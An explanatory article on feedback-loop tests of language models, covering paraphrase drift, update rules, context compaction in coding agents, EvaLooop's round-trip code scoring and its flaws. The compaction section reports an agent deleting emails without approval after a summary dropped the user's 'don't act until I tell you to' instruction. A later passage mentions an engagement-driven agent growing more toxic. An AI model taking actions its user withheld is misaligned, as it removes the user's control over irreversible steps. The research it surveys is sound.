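# Feedback-loop tests of language models: how robustness changes when a model's output becomes its next input

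## What a feedback-loop test is

A feedback-loop test measures how a language model behaves when text it has produced becomes part of its next input. The tester gives the model a starting text and an instruction, puts the output into the next input, and repeats. Each repetition is a round. After some number of rounds, the tester compares the text, answers or behaviour with those at the start. Most benchmarks are one-pass tests, in which every input comes from outside the model and the tester scores each output once and doesn't use it again.

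Here is an invented example of what can happen between rounds. An engineer's report contains the sentence "The inspection suggests that the bridge may need repairs within five years." Someone asks a model to paraphrase it, then to paraphrase the paraphrase, then to do so once more:

1. "According to the inspection, the bridge could need repairs in the next five years."
2. "The inspection points to repairs on the bridge in the next five years."
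3. "The inspection shows that the bridge needs repairs in the next five years."

The last line states as a finding what the original stated as a possibility, though each paraphrase seems reasonable next to the line before it. "Could need" is a fair substitute for "may need". The second paraphrase looks like a tightening because "points to" still sounds tentative, and an editor would change "points to" to "shows" without thinking. This makes it hard to say at which step the "may" was lost.

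Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured this by having five models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports and a judge model compare how certain each version sounded. Claude 4.5 (H) raised the certainty in 20% of the examples after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. With scientific findings, though, most of the shift came with the first output. Whether errors build up therefore depends on the text, and multiplying the one-round figure won't give the five-round figure.

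Such losses are also easy to miss. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, made a single change of modality, frequency or precision in passages on 80 topics, then asked four judge models whether the meaning was preserved. Rewording the rest of the passage, while leaving the altered sentence as it was, raised the rate of false approval by 23 to 60 percentage points. Only three of the contrasts met Kaliutau's preset coverage and control criteria, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. A loop that rewrites the whole text each round hides changes in the same way.

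### What one-pass tests find, and what they leave out

One-pass robustness tests perturb the input, which means changing it deliberately to see how the output changes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) used the kind of mistakes people make, such as "Who was the firsdt governor of Alaska?" BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 90.4 on sorting unaltered questions by type. Its score fell to 77.4 with an inserted character and to 65.7 with words replaced by synonyms.

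Bigger models still have this problem, though to a lesser degree. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and open-weight models of the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on standard benchmarks, with typos, stray quotation marks, added personas and paraphrases in the questions. Average performance fell by as much as about 21%. A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, which is a problem for anyone who picks a model from a leaderboard. The commercial models, which newer ones have since superseded, were less affected than the weakest open ones. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst perturbation in each category lowered performance by an average of 2.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.1% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 11.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

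The same study scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, then splits the variation in a model's scores into two parts. One part arises because some questions are hard however they are worded. The other comes from questions the model gets right under some wordings and wrong under others. For some models, this second part reached half of the total. That share is an upper bound on the effect of wording, because Romanou and colleagues ran each case only once and couldn't distinguish answers that flipped by chance from those that flipped because of a perturbation such as a typo.

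The study never fed a model's output back in as input, and its grid of results has a row for each question and a column for each perturbation but nothing for successive rounds. Even the harshest experiment, which applied two perturbations to the same question and cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, made both changes to the input before the model ran.

A one-pass score doesn't show how much a model will lose over repeated rewrites. Suppose a model keeps 98% of the facts in a text the first time it rewrites it. If every later round kept the same share of the facts still there, about 67% ($0.98^{20}$) would remain after 20 rounds. But the loss may also stop after the first round, because the text has reached a form that the model reproduces faithfully, or it may speed up, because mistakes already in the text lead to more mistakes.

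In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested whether the first output predicts the later ones. They passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 model calls, using models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length at each step. The distributions of these properties late in the chain often differed significantly from those after the first output. A bias too small to notice in a single output can therefore determine the text's properties by the end of the chain.

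### The loop, step by step

The state is all the text the model can see at the start of a round. Call it $X_t$ in round $t$. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, splits each round into two steps, a draw and an update. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\text{draw: } Y_t \sim p_\theta(\text{text} \mid f, X_t) \qquad \text{update: } X_{t+1} = U(X_t, Y_t)$$

The model draws an output $Y_t$ from the probabilities it assigns to possible texts, given the current state $X_t$ and an instruction $f$ such as "paraphrase this". The model's weights, $\theta$, stay the same throughout. The update rule $U$ then combines the old state and the new output into the next state. Whoever builds the loop chooses the update rule, which is usually a few lines of ordinary code.

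Most tests use one of three rules. The table shows each rule applied to the bridge sentence, in a simplified example where the model produces the same three paraphrases every time.

| Update rule | What the next state contains | State after three rounds | Counterpart in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append | The old state, then the output | The original and all three paraphrases | Full transcripts, accumulated tool logs |
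| Replace | The output alone | The third paraphrase | A summary that takes the place of its source |
| Dialog | The old state, then the output under a speaker's name | The original and all three paraphrases, each paraphrase with a speaker's name | Chats between users, assistants and other agents |

Under the replace rule, "may" is permanently lost, because a fourth paraphrase starts from "the bridge needs repairs" and nothing in that input shows that the claim was uncertain. Under the append rule, the original sentence is still in the state, so a fourth paraphrase could restore the doubt. It might not, because the state now also contains a flat assertion closer to the end. The dialog rule keeps the same sentences but labels each with its speaker, such as an inspector or a councillor. The next output is then likely to be a reply, and the loop drifts from paraphrasing the sentence to discussing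 the bridge.

In practice, the assumption of identical outputs fails after the first round because each rule gives the model a different input. Kaplanski found that much of the apparent fragility of replace loops comes from the rule itself.

Append loops also have a length limit, because a model accepts only so much text and testers often set a lower cap. Kaplanski's main experiments kept only the latest 12,000 characters, so an append loop that ran long enough also lost its starting text. Many working systems combine the rules by pinning the original task at the top, where nothing overwrites it, and compressing the history below.

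### Tokens, temperature and perturbations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about three quarters of a word in English. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding method picks one. Suppose that after "The bridge" the model gives "may" a probability of 50%, "will" 30% and "could" 20%.

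Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "may". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so "will" turns up in about three runs out of ten. Temperature adjusts how adventurous the draw is. At temperature $T$, each probability $p_i$ becomes

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of "may" rises to 66% and that of "could" falls to 11%. At 2, they are 42% and 26%, so unlikely tokens are chosen more often. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. The paraphrases in the radiology study were sampled at temperature 1 with a "top-p" of 0.9, which restricts the choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

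Greedy decoding makes the model nearly a fixed function of its input, though tiny rounding differences between runs can change the output when two tokens are almost tied. Two greedy loops from the same start should therefore stay the same, while two sampled loops soon diverge even without a perturbation. The noise floor is how often two unperturbed runs end differently by chance alone, and a tester needs to measure it before attributing a difference to anything else.

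Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding consistently distorted certainty more than sampling did, mainly by increasing it.

Perturbations can also be deterministic or stochastic. A deterministic perturbation, such as putting the whole prompt in capitals, always gives the same result for the same text. A stochastic one involves a new random draw each time, such as swapping a random 5% of the words. The two can behave quite differently over many rounds. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software library with 68 ready-made perturbations, one of which turns a question into "What Is The Capital Of France". A reader sees the same question, but the model receives a different sequence of tokens. The library also takes a seed, a number that fixes the random draw, so a tester can replay a stochastic perturbation exactly.

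Whether a perturbation preserves meaning also needs to be checked. In Tran's validation, a judge model found the meaning intact in every pair with altered formatting or padding, but in only 74% of the pairs with word-level changes such as typos and dropped words. A perturbation that changes the meaning affects a one-pass test only once, but in a loop the altered meaning enters the state and every later round builds on it.

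In a loop, unlike in a one-pass test, the tester must also choose when to apply the change. The tester can alter only the starting text, alter the instruction for the entire run, change the state in every round, or let the loop settle and inject a text halfway through. These are separate experiments, and a result from one can't be assumed to hold for the others.

### Four processes that share the name

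Researchers use the word "feedback" for at least four processes, which differ in what comes back and what it changes.

The smallest feedback loop occurs within each answer, because a model generates text one token at a time and each token joins the input for the next. In a feedback-loop test, all of this happens within one round.

A feedback-loop test examines what happens when a model's complete output becomes part of its next prompt. The model's weights stay frozen, and only the input text changes.

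A model's output can also act on the outside world, and the model then receives the results as input. A coding agent, for example, edits a file, runs the tests and receives the error messages. This feedback can help, since a failing test may expose a mistake that rereading would not. It can also do harm. In 2024, Pan and colleagues described how an agent that wrote posts for engagement and could see its earlier posts made them more toxic as engagement rose.

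In the slowest feedback loop, developers train a new model on text that an older one wrote, so the weights change. Over several generations, such models can collapse towards their most likely outputs and lose rare ones. Kaplanski rightly separates this from loops with a frozen model, because a text that degrades over 30 rounds is no evidence that a model trained on such text would degrade, or vice versa.

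### Where the idea comes from

Researchers worried about token-by-token errors before today's chatbots existed. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) pointed out that text generators were trained to predict the next word after correct, human-written words. In use, they had to continue from their own words, some of them wrong, which they had not been trained to do. The paper called this mismatch exposure bias and argued that errors would quickly accumulate.

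Studies of whether errors accumulate when a model continues its own output have reached conflicting results. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) gave a model 100-word openings taken from real text, the model's own output, shuffled text or random words, and examined how it continued. If errors must accumulate, a garbled opening should lead to text that keeps getting worse, but the continuations cast doubt on that. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) found that errors do accumulate and hurt the quality of the text, and that perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, doesn't capture this. Because recovery is possible, a feedback-loop test has to measure accumulation rather than assume it, and a poorly chosen score can miss accumulation that is there.

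Back-and-forth translation is the popular forerunner of feedback-loop tests. People who cannot read Portuguese translate a sentence into it and back, and judge the software by the result. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, showed how misleading this can be. One free system turned "tit for tat" into the meaningless "melharuco para o tat", then translated that back into "tit for tat". Over 20 pairs of translations, the correlation between the quality of the outward and return translations was –0.04 on BLEU, a score that counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation. On another automatic score it was 0.61, which Somers still considered too weak to be useful. He concedes that human judges might have found a stronger relationship. Any test that applies a transformation and then its inverse has the same problem, because the final output can be good even when the intermediate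 one is bad, and a tester who sees only a bad final output can't tell which step failed.

The multi-round design comes from psychology. In 1932 Frederic Bartlett had people retell stories and descriptions in a chain, each working from the previous person's version, as in the game of telephone. Details dropped out along the way. Perez and colleagues used this design with models in place of people. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) applied it to chains of translations and found that adding languages or models often increased the distortion, while a lower temperature or a stricter prompt reduced it.

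### Where such loops run in practice

Coding agents are the clearest case. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's Codex shares with Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents. The agent sends its accumulated record to the model, carries out the action the model requests, adds both the reply and the result to the record, and repeats. One user request can trigger dozens of rounds. So far, this is an append loop that also includes observations from outside the model.

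When the record grows too long, most agents have the model summarise the history and then replace the history with the summary. This is the replace rule. When the record fills up again, the next summary builds on the earlier one. Agents could avoid this by summarising the full stored history afresh each time, but Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, for a session of 800,000 tokens on Claude Fable 5, this would cost about 13 dollars and take about 26 minutes of writing per user request. Agents therefore keep summarising earlier summaries. Codex displays a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

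This arrangement is common but not universal. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex all summarise the record once it passes a set length, and Aider does so recursively. Agentless, another system in the survey, has no such loop because each call to the model starts without history.

A single summary can drop an instruction that an agent needs to follow. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Before any summary, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After one summary and a prompt to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left the instruction out. In wider tests with several summarisers,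 an average of only 17% of such side instructions survived. Later summaries can't restore the instruction unless someone repeats it, and repeating it only reduced the deletions to 13 sessions in 100.

Some designers try to keep a model from summarizing its own summaries. *CliffCompaction* (2026) describes a method that keeps word-for-word excerpts instead of summaries and discards the old excerpts at the next compaction. The text doesn't drift because it is never reworded, but the early material is gone after two compactions.

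The other everyday loop is repeated revision, in which a person keeps asking for a better draft and the model works from its last one. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) reports a test of this with 38 research briefs, each setting fixed constraints for a proposal. After repeated requests to improve their proposals, the seven models could still restate the constraints almost perfectly, but the proposals stopped meeting them. In more than half of their runs, four of the models broke a constraint they had just restated correctly, according to one judge's scoring. A second judge's scoring put the number of such models at six.

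## Building a loop that can be scored, with program code as the example

The first round of a feedback loop is easy to score because the benchmark supplies both the input and the right answer. From the second round on, the input is the model's previous output, and nobody has prepared an answer for it. A judge model could assess each output, but Kaliutau's experiment showed how often judges approve a text whose meaning has changed. Surface properties such as length and toxicity, which Perez and colleagues tracked, can be measured in any round but don't show whether the text is still correct.

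The usual solution is to pair a task with its inverse. The model describes a program in words, then writes a program from the description. Because the result is also a program, the tester can compare it with the original. The same idea works for documents, where a model makes an edit and then undoes it.

Program code suits the method because programs can be compared by their results rather than their wording. Two programs can share no variable names and still return the same result for every input. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the results, can confirm much of this automatically, but a program may pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought to include.

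Describing code and writing it from a description are only loosely inverse, because many different programs fit one description. The loop therefore has to preserve the program's behaviour, but not its exact text. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) is stricter and requires the inverse step to reconstruct the original input exactly. This avoids disputes about what counts as equivalent, but it rules out most tasks involving ordinary language.

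### One round trip, starting from working code

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) started from code that people had already written and tested. The researchers removed a few lines from a Python file, had a model describe them in at most 128 characters, and put the description in the gap as a to-do comment. The same model then wrote new lines from the comment. The round trip counted as correct if the project's unit tests still passed.

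One description might be unusually good or bad, so they drew several and averaged:

$$\text{RTC}(x) \approx \frac{1}{N_f N_b}\sum_{y}\sum_{\hat{x}} \text{sim}(\hat{x}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the original code, $y$ is a description of it, and $\hat{x}$ is the code written from that description. $N_f$ is the number of descriptions (usually three) and $N_b$ is the number of programs per description (one). The function sim is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. In one example, Gemini Pro's first description left out the condition under which the lines should run, the second included it, and the third was wrong. Only the second led to working code, so the score was 1/3.

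Several details of this design carry over to longer loops. Before using a piece of code, Allamanis and colleagues deleted it and ran the tests again. Deleting about 40% of the pieces didn't change the results, and keeping those pieces would have given models credit for code that no test examined. The measure used to compare outputs also matters. On the related task of editing code, Gemini Pro reproduced the edit exactly in 12.9% of cases and the smaller Gemini Nano 2 in 5.2%. Their scores on BLEU, which measures word overlap, were much closer, at 73.7 and 72.3, because most of an edited file is unchanged.

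A model could also get a perfect score without understanding the code, by copying it out instead of describing it and then copying it back in the second step. The 128-character limit makes this harder. A model may also be able to infer the missing code from the rest of the file, so Allamanis and colleagues repeated the second step with the comment "TODO: Implement." in place of the description. They subtracted this score from the original and called the difference the lift. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Gemini Pro scored 34.8% with a lift of 19.6 points, which means it rebuilt about 15% of the functions without a description.

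Across seven models, all from early 2024 or before, scores on HumanEval round trips correlated at 0.96 with pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. The method is therefore a reasonable substitute where no benchmark exists. However, a low score doesn't show whether the description or the new code was at fault. Somers found the same problem with translation.

### Consistent but wrong

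A loop that begins with a task description has an extra problem, because the model writes the first program too, and that program may be wrong. If the tester then uses it as the reference, the model can get full marks by repeating its own mistake. *InverseCoder* (2024) includes a measure of this kind, which checks whether

$$M(M^{-1}(M(x))) = M(x).$$

$M$ is the model writing a program from problem $x$, $M^{-1}$ is the same model summarising a program, and the equals sign means that the two programs do the same thing. The measure doesn't check whether the first program solves $x$, so it gives little evidence of correctness. *InverseCoder* uses it to compare how well a model writes code with how well it summarises code, which is a fair use.

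IdentityChain, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the same weakness. As *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2024) describes it, the method compares a program written from a human description with one written from the model's summary of its previous program. Its score, Test Output Match, compares the exact outputs on every test, including error messages. This picks up differences that a pass-or-fail score would miss, but two programs that fail in the same way still count as a match. Min and colleagues treated self-consistency as separate from accuracy, so the score isn't wrong as a measure of self-consistency, but it is misleading when read as a measure of reliability.

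In an example from *EVALOOP* (Fang, Ding and Xu, 2025), a model was asked to write a function that finds the unique element in a sorted array. It wrote a binary search that fails when there is more than one such element, summarised it, and then wrote almost the same function again, with the variables "left" and "right" renamed "low" and "high". The two programs return the same output for every input, even when that output is wrong.

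Fang and colleagues make a similar criticism of Round-Trip Correctness, but it doesn't apply, because Allamanis and colleagues start from tested code and rerun the tests at the end. Fang and colleagues describe the method as starting from a prompt and trusting the resulting code.

### How EvaLooop works

Fang and colleagues built their own test, EvaLooop, so that a wrong program can't become the reference. For each task, it runs as follows:

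1. The model receives a short description of a programming task and writes a Python function.
2. The benchmark's tests run on the function. If any test fails, the loop ends for that task.
3. If every test passes, the same model summarises its function in one sentence.
4. The summary takes the place of the old description and the next round begins, up to a maximum of ten.

All ten rounds use the same tests for scoring, because the loop should leave the task unchanged. A faithful summary of a correct function describes a function that passes the same tests. The tasks come from MBPP Plus, a set of 378 short Python problems with 35 times as many tests as the benchmark it extends.

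The first version of the study, from May 2025, covered 17 models. In October 2025 Fang, Ding and Xu, in *EVALOOOP*, extended it to 96 and changed the score. Their main illustration is a run by OpenAI's o3-mini. The task was to check whether a list "forms a full sequence of consecutive integers without any duplicates". In round one the model wrote a correct function, which included the test

`max(lst) - min(lst) + 1 == len(lst)`

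For the list [1, 2, 2, 3], the left side is 3 and the length is 4, so the function correctly returns False. By round five, the description required only "an unbroken sequence of consecutive integers from its minimum to its maximum value". The new function turned the list into a set, which discards duplicates, and compared it with the full range, so it returns True for [1, 2, 2, 3] and failed the tests.

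The error was in the summary: the round-five description omits the words "without any duplicates", and the new function is a reasonable answer to that description. Fang and colleagues instead call the description semantically equivalent to the original and treat the failure as a lapse in the model's reasoning. The bridge report had a similar error, where a paraphrase that looked harmless dropped the word "may".

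In a later revision of the paper, Fang and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of failure by having GPT-5.2 classify 5,487 failures from rounds two to ten. It attributed 37.3% to summaries that had changed the task and 62.7% to code that failed although the description was still equivalent. The share for summaries may be too low, because GPT-5.2 may have failed to detect losses like the one above, which the researchers themselves missed.

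Some summaries were accurate but made the task harder, because a model that summarises code tends to mention how the code works. In one case, a request to find a largest sum became an instruction to use Kadane's algorithm, one method of finding it. The researchers collected 46 reworded descriptions on which several models had failed and gave them to 30 strong models. On the worst description, 18 of the 30 solved the original task but not the reworded version. That figure isn't typical, because the researchers chose these descriptions for causing failures. On another task, eight models did worse with the new wording and six did better.

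### What the test assertion holds in place

The two prompts that Fang and colleagues print for o3-mini, from rounds one and five, end with the same line:

`assert check_Consecutive([1,2,3,4,5]) == True`

The model didn't write this assertion into its summary, since the instruction asks for one sentence beginning "write a python function to". The software that runs the loop must therefore be adding it back, presumably in every round. So EvaLooop follows the replace rule for the description but keeps part of the original prompt fixed.

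The assertion is needed because the tests call the function by name, and a model that chose a different name would fail every test for that reason alone. It also specifies the types of the input and output and gives one worked example. It didn't help with the duplicates, because [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] contains none.

For other tasks, the assertion reveals nearly everything the function should do. One MBPP Plus problem includes the line `assert reverse_words("python program")==("program python")`, from which most programmers could write the function without a description. On such a task, the model might pass all ten rounds even if its summary decayed into nonsense. Allamanis and colleagues note that examples of input and output make a real difference, and they cite the lack of such examples as one reason round-trip scores on HumanEval are lower than ordinary scores.

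To measure how much the assertion contributes to the score, a tester could replace the summary with "write a Python function", keep the assertion as a fixed example, and count how many tasks the model still solves. EvaLooop has no such control, so its scores reflect the combined effect of the summary and the assertion.

The assertion also weakens one of the study's broader claims. Fang and colleagues suggest that lasting many rounds is a sign of understanding, while a model that has memorised solutions from its training data will fail once the description changes. But MBPP has been public since 2021, and the function's name comes back in every round, so a model that had memorised the solution under that name could reproduce it each time regardless of the summary.

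### The score, worked through

The result for each model is a single number, the Average Sustainable Loops or ASL:

$$\text{ASL} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} n_i \, i^2 \, s_i}{M\,T}$$

$M$ is the maximum number of rounds, $T$ the number of tasks and $n_i$ the number of tasks that lasted exactly $i$ rounds. The factor $s_i$ is the average similarity, between 0 and 1, of the tasks that lasted $i$ rounds. A task's similarity is the average score of its successful rounds. Each successful round scores 1, except the last one before a failure. GPT-4 Turbo scores that round by comparing the last description that worked with the one that failed, taking the code into account. A task that completes all $M$ rounds has a similarity of 1.

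Take an invented model with 100 tasks and a limit of ten rounds:

| Rounds passed | Tasks | Similarity | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.90 | 10 × 4 × 0.90 = 36 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.95 | 10 × 25 × 0.95 = 237.5 |
| 10 | 60 | 1.00 | 60 × 100 × 1.00 = 6,000 |

The sum is 6,273.5. Dividing by $10 \times 100$ gives an ASL of 6.27. The plain average number of rounds is $(20 + 50 + 600)/100 = 6.7$.

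Because the ASL squares the number of rounds a task lasts, a task lasting five rounds counts as 2.5, one lasting two counts as 0.4, and one lasting all ten counts as 10. The ASL is therefore not an average number of loops, despite its name. Fang and colleagues chose squaring because they regard long survival as stronger evidence of robustness than early success. In the example, about 96% of the score comes from the 60 tasks that survived to the end, so the ASL is close to ten times the share of survivors. The published scores therefore give an upper limit on that share. The best model scored 7.786, so at most 78% of its tasks can have lasted all ten rounds.

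A larger problem is that the score mixes the ability to solve a task with the ability to keep solving it. The invented model solved 80 tasks at first and kept solving 60, or 75% of them. Suppose a second model solves only 62 at first, keeps solving 60, and loses the other two after five rounds. It retains 97% of its initially solved tasks, but it ranks lower because its ASL is about 6.05. Something similar happened in the first version of the study, where Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had the higher pass rate in the last three rounds but o3-mini had the higher ASL, 7.46 against 7.38. To measure robustness alone, a study should also report the share of initially solved tasks that the model still solves at the end.

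The similarity factor has very little effect on the ASL. Every round but the last counts as 1, so the factor for a task that lasted five rounds can't fall below 0.8. In the example, the worst possible scores from the judge would give an ASL of 6.22 and the best 6.29, so errors by the judge would hardly change the result. Three software engineering experts agreed with 92% of the 100 scores they reviewed.

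The effect the factor does have is odd. Fang and colleagues interpret high similarity at the point of failure as a sudden collapse, because the model failed although the description had barely changed. Yet the formula gives that model more credit than one that failed after a misleading summary. A tester would learn more from counting the two kinds of failure separately than from multiplying them into the score.

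### What 96 models did

Over ten rounds, the pass rate fell by 2.65 to 47.62 percentage points, depending on the model. The steadiest model passed 10 fewer of the 378 tasks by the end, and the least steady passed 180 fewer. The table shows some of the results from October 2025, with each model's rank by ASL and how much it differs from the model's rank by first-round accuracy.

| Model | ASL | Rank | Change from first-round rank |
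|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.786 | 1 | up 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | 7.689 | 2 | up 6 |
| o4-mini | 7.317 | 9 | down 8 |
| o1 | 7.285 | 11 | down 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.839 | 25 | up 12 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 6.490 | 35 | up 12 |
| GLM-4.5 | 6.226 | 44 | down 19 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.224 | 65 | down 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.640 | 86 | down 10 |
| GLM-4-32B | 1.959 | 91 | down 26 |

Fang and colleagues' ranking of 96 models in the loop was close to the ranking on an ordinary one-pass test. Models moved 6.9 places on average, and fewer than one pair in ten swapped order. These results contradict their conclusion that initial skill does not correlate with sustained robustness. Although 88 models changed rank, most models in a list of 96 with many near-ties will move a place or two for almost any reason.

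The falls of 20 places or more are harder to dismiss. Llama 4 Scout fell from 36th by first-round accuracy to 65th by ASL, which matters to someone choosing a model for repeated rewriting. Size was a poor guide to rank. Llama-3.1-405B came 28th and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B came 13th, though the smaller model was built for programming.

The limit of 1,024 tokens per output may explain some of the low scores, because models that reason at length before answering can use it up before they reach the code. The original Qwen3-235B-A22B, which reasons by default, ranked 77th, while the later version that answers directly ranked second. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, another reasoning model, fell 17 places to 87th. Anyone repeating the experiment should record how many outputs hit the limit, so that truncated answers aren't mistaken for lost robustness.

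To test whether the score is related to performance on practical work, Fang and colleagues compared 15 of the models' scores with their results on SWE-bench, where models fix real bugs in software projects. The rank correlation was 0.586, but with so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.85. They also don't report the correlation for first-round accuracy, which might predict the SWE-bench results just as well.

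### Translation through five languages

EvaLooop also has a version without descriptions. The model translates a working Python program into PHP, then Ruby, JavaScript, Perl and back to Python, and tests check the program after each step. On 375 tasks, the pass rates of 16 models ended 32.00 to 54.13 points below their initial accuracy in Python. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had the highest ASL at 2.89, followed by o3-mini at 2.83, and Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest at 1.29. With only five steps, the maximum ASL is 5, so these scores aren't comparable with the ten-round ones.

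The steep falls over such a short chain don't necessarily show that errors build up. Each step is a different task, and a model that writes poor Perl will produce failing programs at the fourth step even if the JavaScript it receives is correct. The stricter MBPP Plus tests also apply only to the Python stages, so a mistake made in Ruby could pass the weaker tests there and be caught only at the end. Translating each original program directly into each language would provide a baseline for separating the model's weakness in particular languages from accumulated errors.

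Fang and colleagues set two conditions for extending the method to other pairs of tasks. The output of each task must be a valid input for the other, and the full cycle must preserve the meaning. Making code faster fails the first condition because the faster version doesn't determine what the slow one looked like, and writing a story based on a program fails the second.

### Greedy decoding, sampling and the wording of the summary request

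Most of the results come from greedy decoding. To check whether that matters, Fang and colleagues ran 13 of the models with both greedy decoding and sampling, five times each. Tasks lasted 6.38 rounds on average with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. Sampling can make some tasks last longer and others end sooner, so nearly equal averages don't mean that it had no effect.

The two methods are also no longer equal at higher temperatures. The ASL averaged over the 13 models was 6.45 with greedy decoding, 6.40 at a temperature of 0.2 and 5.99 at 0.8. Nearly all of the loss came from the weaker models. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 2.640 to 1.246 and Codestral-22B from 5.443 to 4.734, while Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 went from 7.689 to 7.686.

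The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the greedy results and the average over four temperatures. The researchers take this as evidence that the ranking is reliable, which it is for telling strong models from weak ones. But the 13 models' scores range from 2.6 to 7.7, and almost any sensible test would keep models that far apart in order. The order near the top is less certain. At a temperature of 0.2, o4-mini scored 7.622 instead of 7.317, which would have put it third in the main table instead of ninth, so much of its "down 8" could be chance.

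Changes to the summary instruction had larger effects. With a shorter request, OpenCoder-8B's score fell from 6.490 to 2.913. With the request laid out under headings, deepseek-coder-7b's fell from 5.423 to 2.428. A wordier request raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 2.640 to 5.189. The rank correlation across wordings was still 0.951, so a high correlation can hide large changes in individual models' scores. The model receives the same instruction in every round of the loop, so a wording that suits it badly can harm its output up to nine times.

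### The case against attack-based tests

The argument for EvaLooop rests partly on the failings of one-pass perturbation tests. Fang and colleagues tried three perturbations, which they call attacks, on the same 13 models: putting the prompt in capitals, adding headings, and padding it with extra instructions. Nine of the models changed by less than 2.5 points under any of them, and o3-mini by no more than 1.1, so these attacks reveal little about models this steady.

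In the other results, which model was more robust depended on the attack. Headings cut deepseek-coder-7b's score from 64.6% to 1.1%, while padding left it at 63.8%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B held steady with headings but fell from 76.2% to 54.5% with padding. Fang and colleagues argue that a loop avoids this dependence because the model generates all the variation itself.

A loop does test something these attacks miss, since a model's own summaries are closer to what it will meet as an agent than a prompt in capitals. But the conflict between attacks is also useful. A developer whose prompts have headings needs to know that deepseek-coder-7b handles them badly, and a single score would hide this. EvaLooop also relies on the tester's choices, which include the wording of the summary request, the pinned assertion, the token limit and the number of rounds. OpenCoder-8B lost no more than two points under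 any of the attacks, yet its ASL more than halved when the summary request was shortened.

Because the loop ends at the first failure, the pass rate can never rise. Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks in the first round and has a 1% chance of failing each of these in every later round, even though the descriptions don't drift. After ten rounds its pass rate would be about 73% ($0.8 \times 0.99^9$), a seven-point fall that feedback didn't cause. A fair control would give the model the original description ten times, with sampling or harmless rewording, and also stop at the first failure. Only a fall larger than the control's is evidence that the loop does damage.

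Stopping early also hides any recovery from an error. Fang and colleagues observe that models sometimes summarize faulty code by describing what it should do instead of what it does. If the loop continued, such a summary could lead to a correct program in the next round. Recording a pass or fail for all ten rounds would take more computation but would show whether errors persist.

Survival can also be a misleading measure of robustness. With greedy decoding, a model may reach a summary and a program that reproduce each other exactly, so every later round is a repeat. If that happens in round three, the task gets full marks for ten rounds although only three tested anything. Counting the distinct summaries in each run would reveal this.

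MBPP Plus consists of short, self-contained functions, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that larger projects might show different patterns. The models are also old by now. The later revision collected failures from some newer ones, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but they are not in the ranking of 96.

The closest results for current models come from a different kind of test. In 2026, Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard tracked code quality across 196 checkpoints in 36 problems, measuring bloat and verbosity as well as correctness. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra solved 69.39% of the checkpoints on the "core" measure but only 16.33% on the "strict" one. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort solved 73.98% on "core" and 14.29% on "strict".

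## Measuring the damage from repeated document edits

EvaLooop drops a program once it fails its tests, but documents rarely fail all at once. A ledger with one wrong amount is still mostly right, so a test of repeated editing needs to score partial damage. In April 2026, three Microsoft researchers, Laban, Schnabel and Neville, published such a test, DELEGATE-52, in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. It covers 52 fields, including accounting, Python code, crystallography, music notation and recipes. It has 310 work environments, each with a real document of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and usually five to ten editing tasks.

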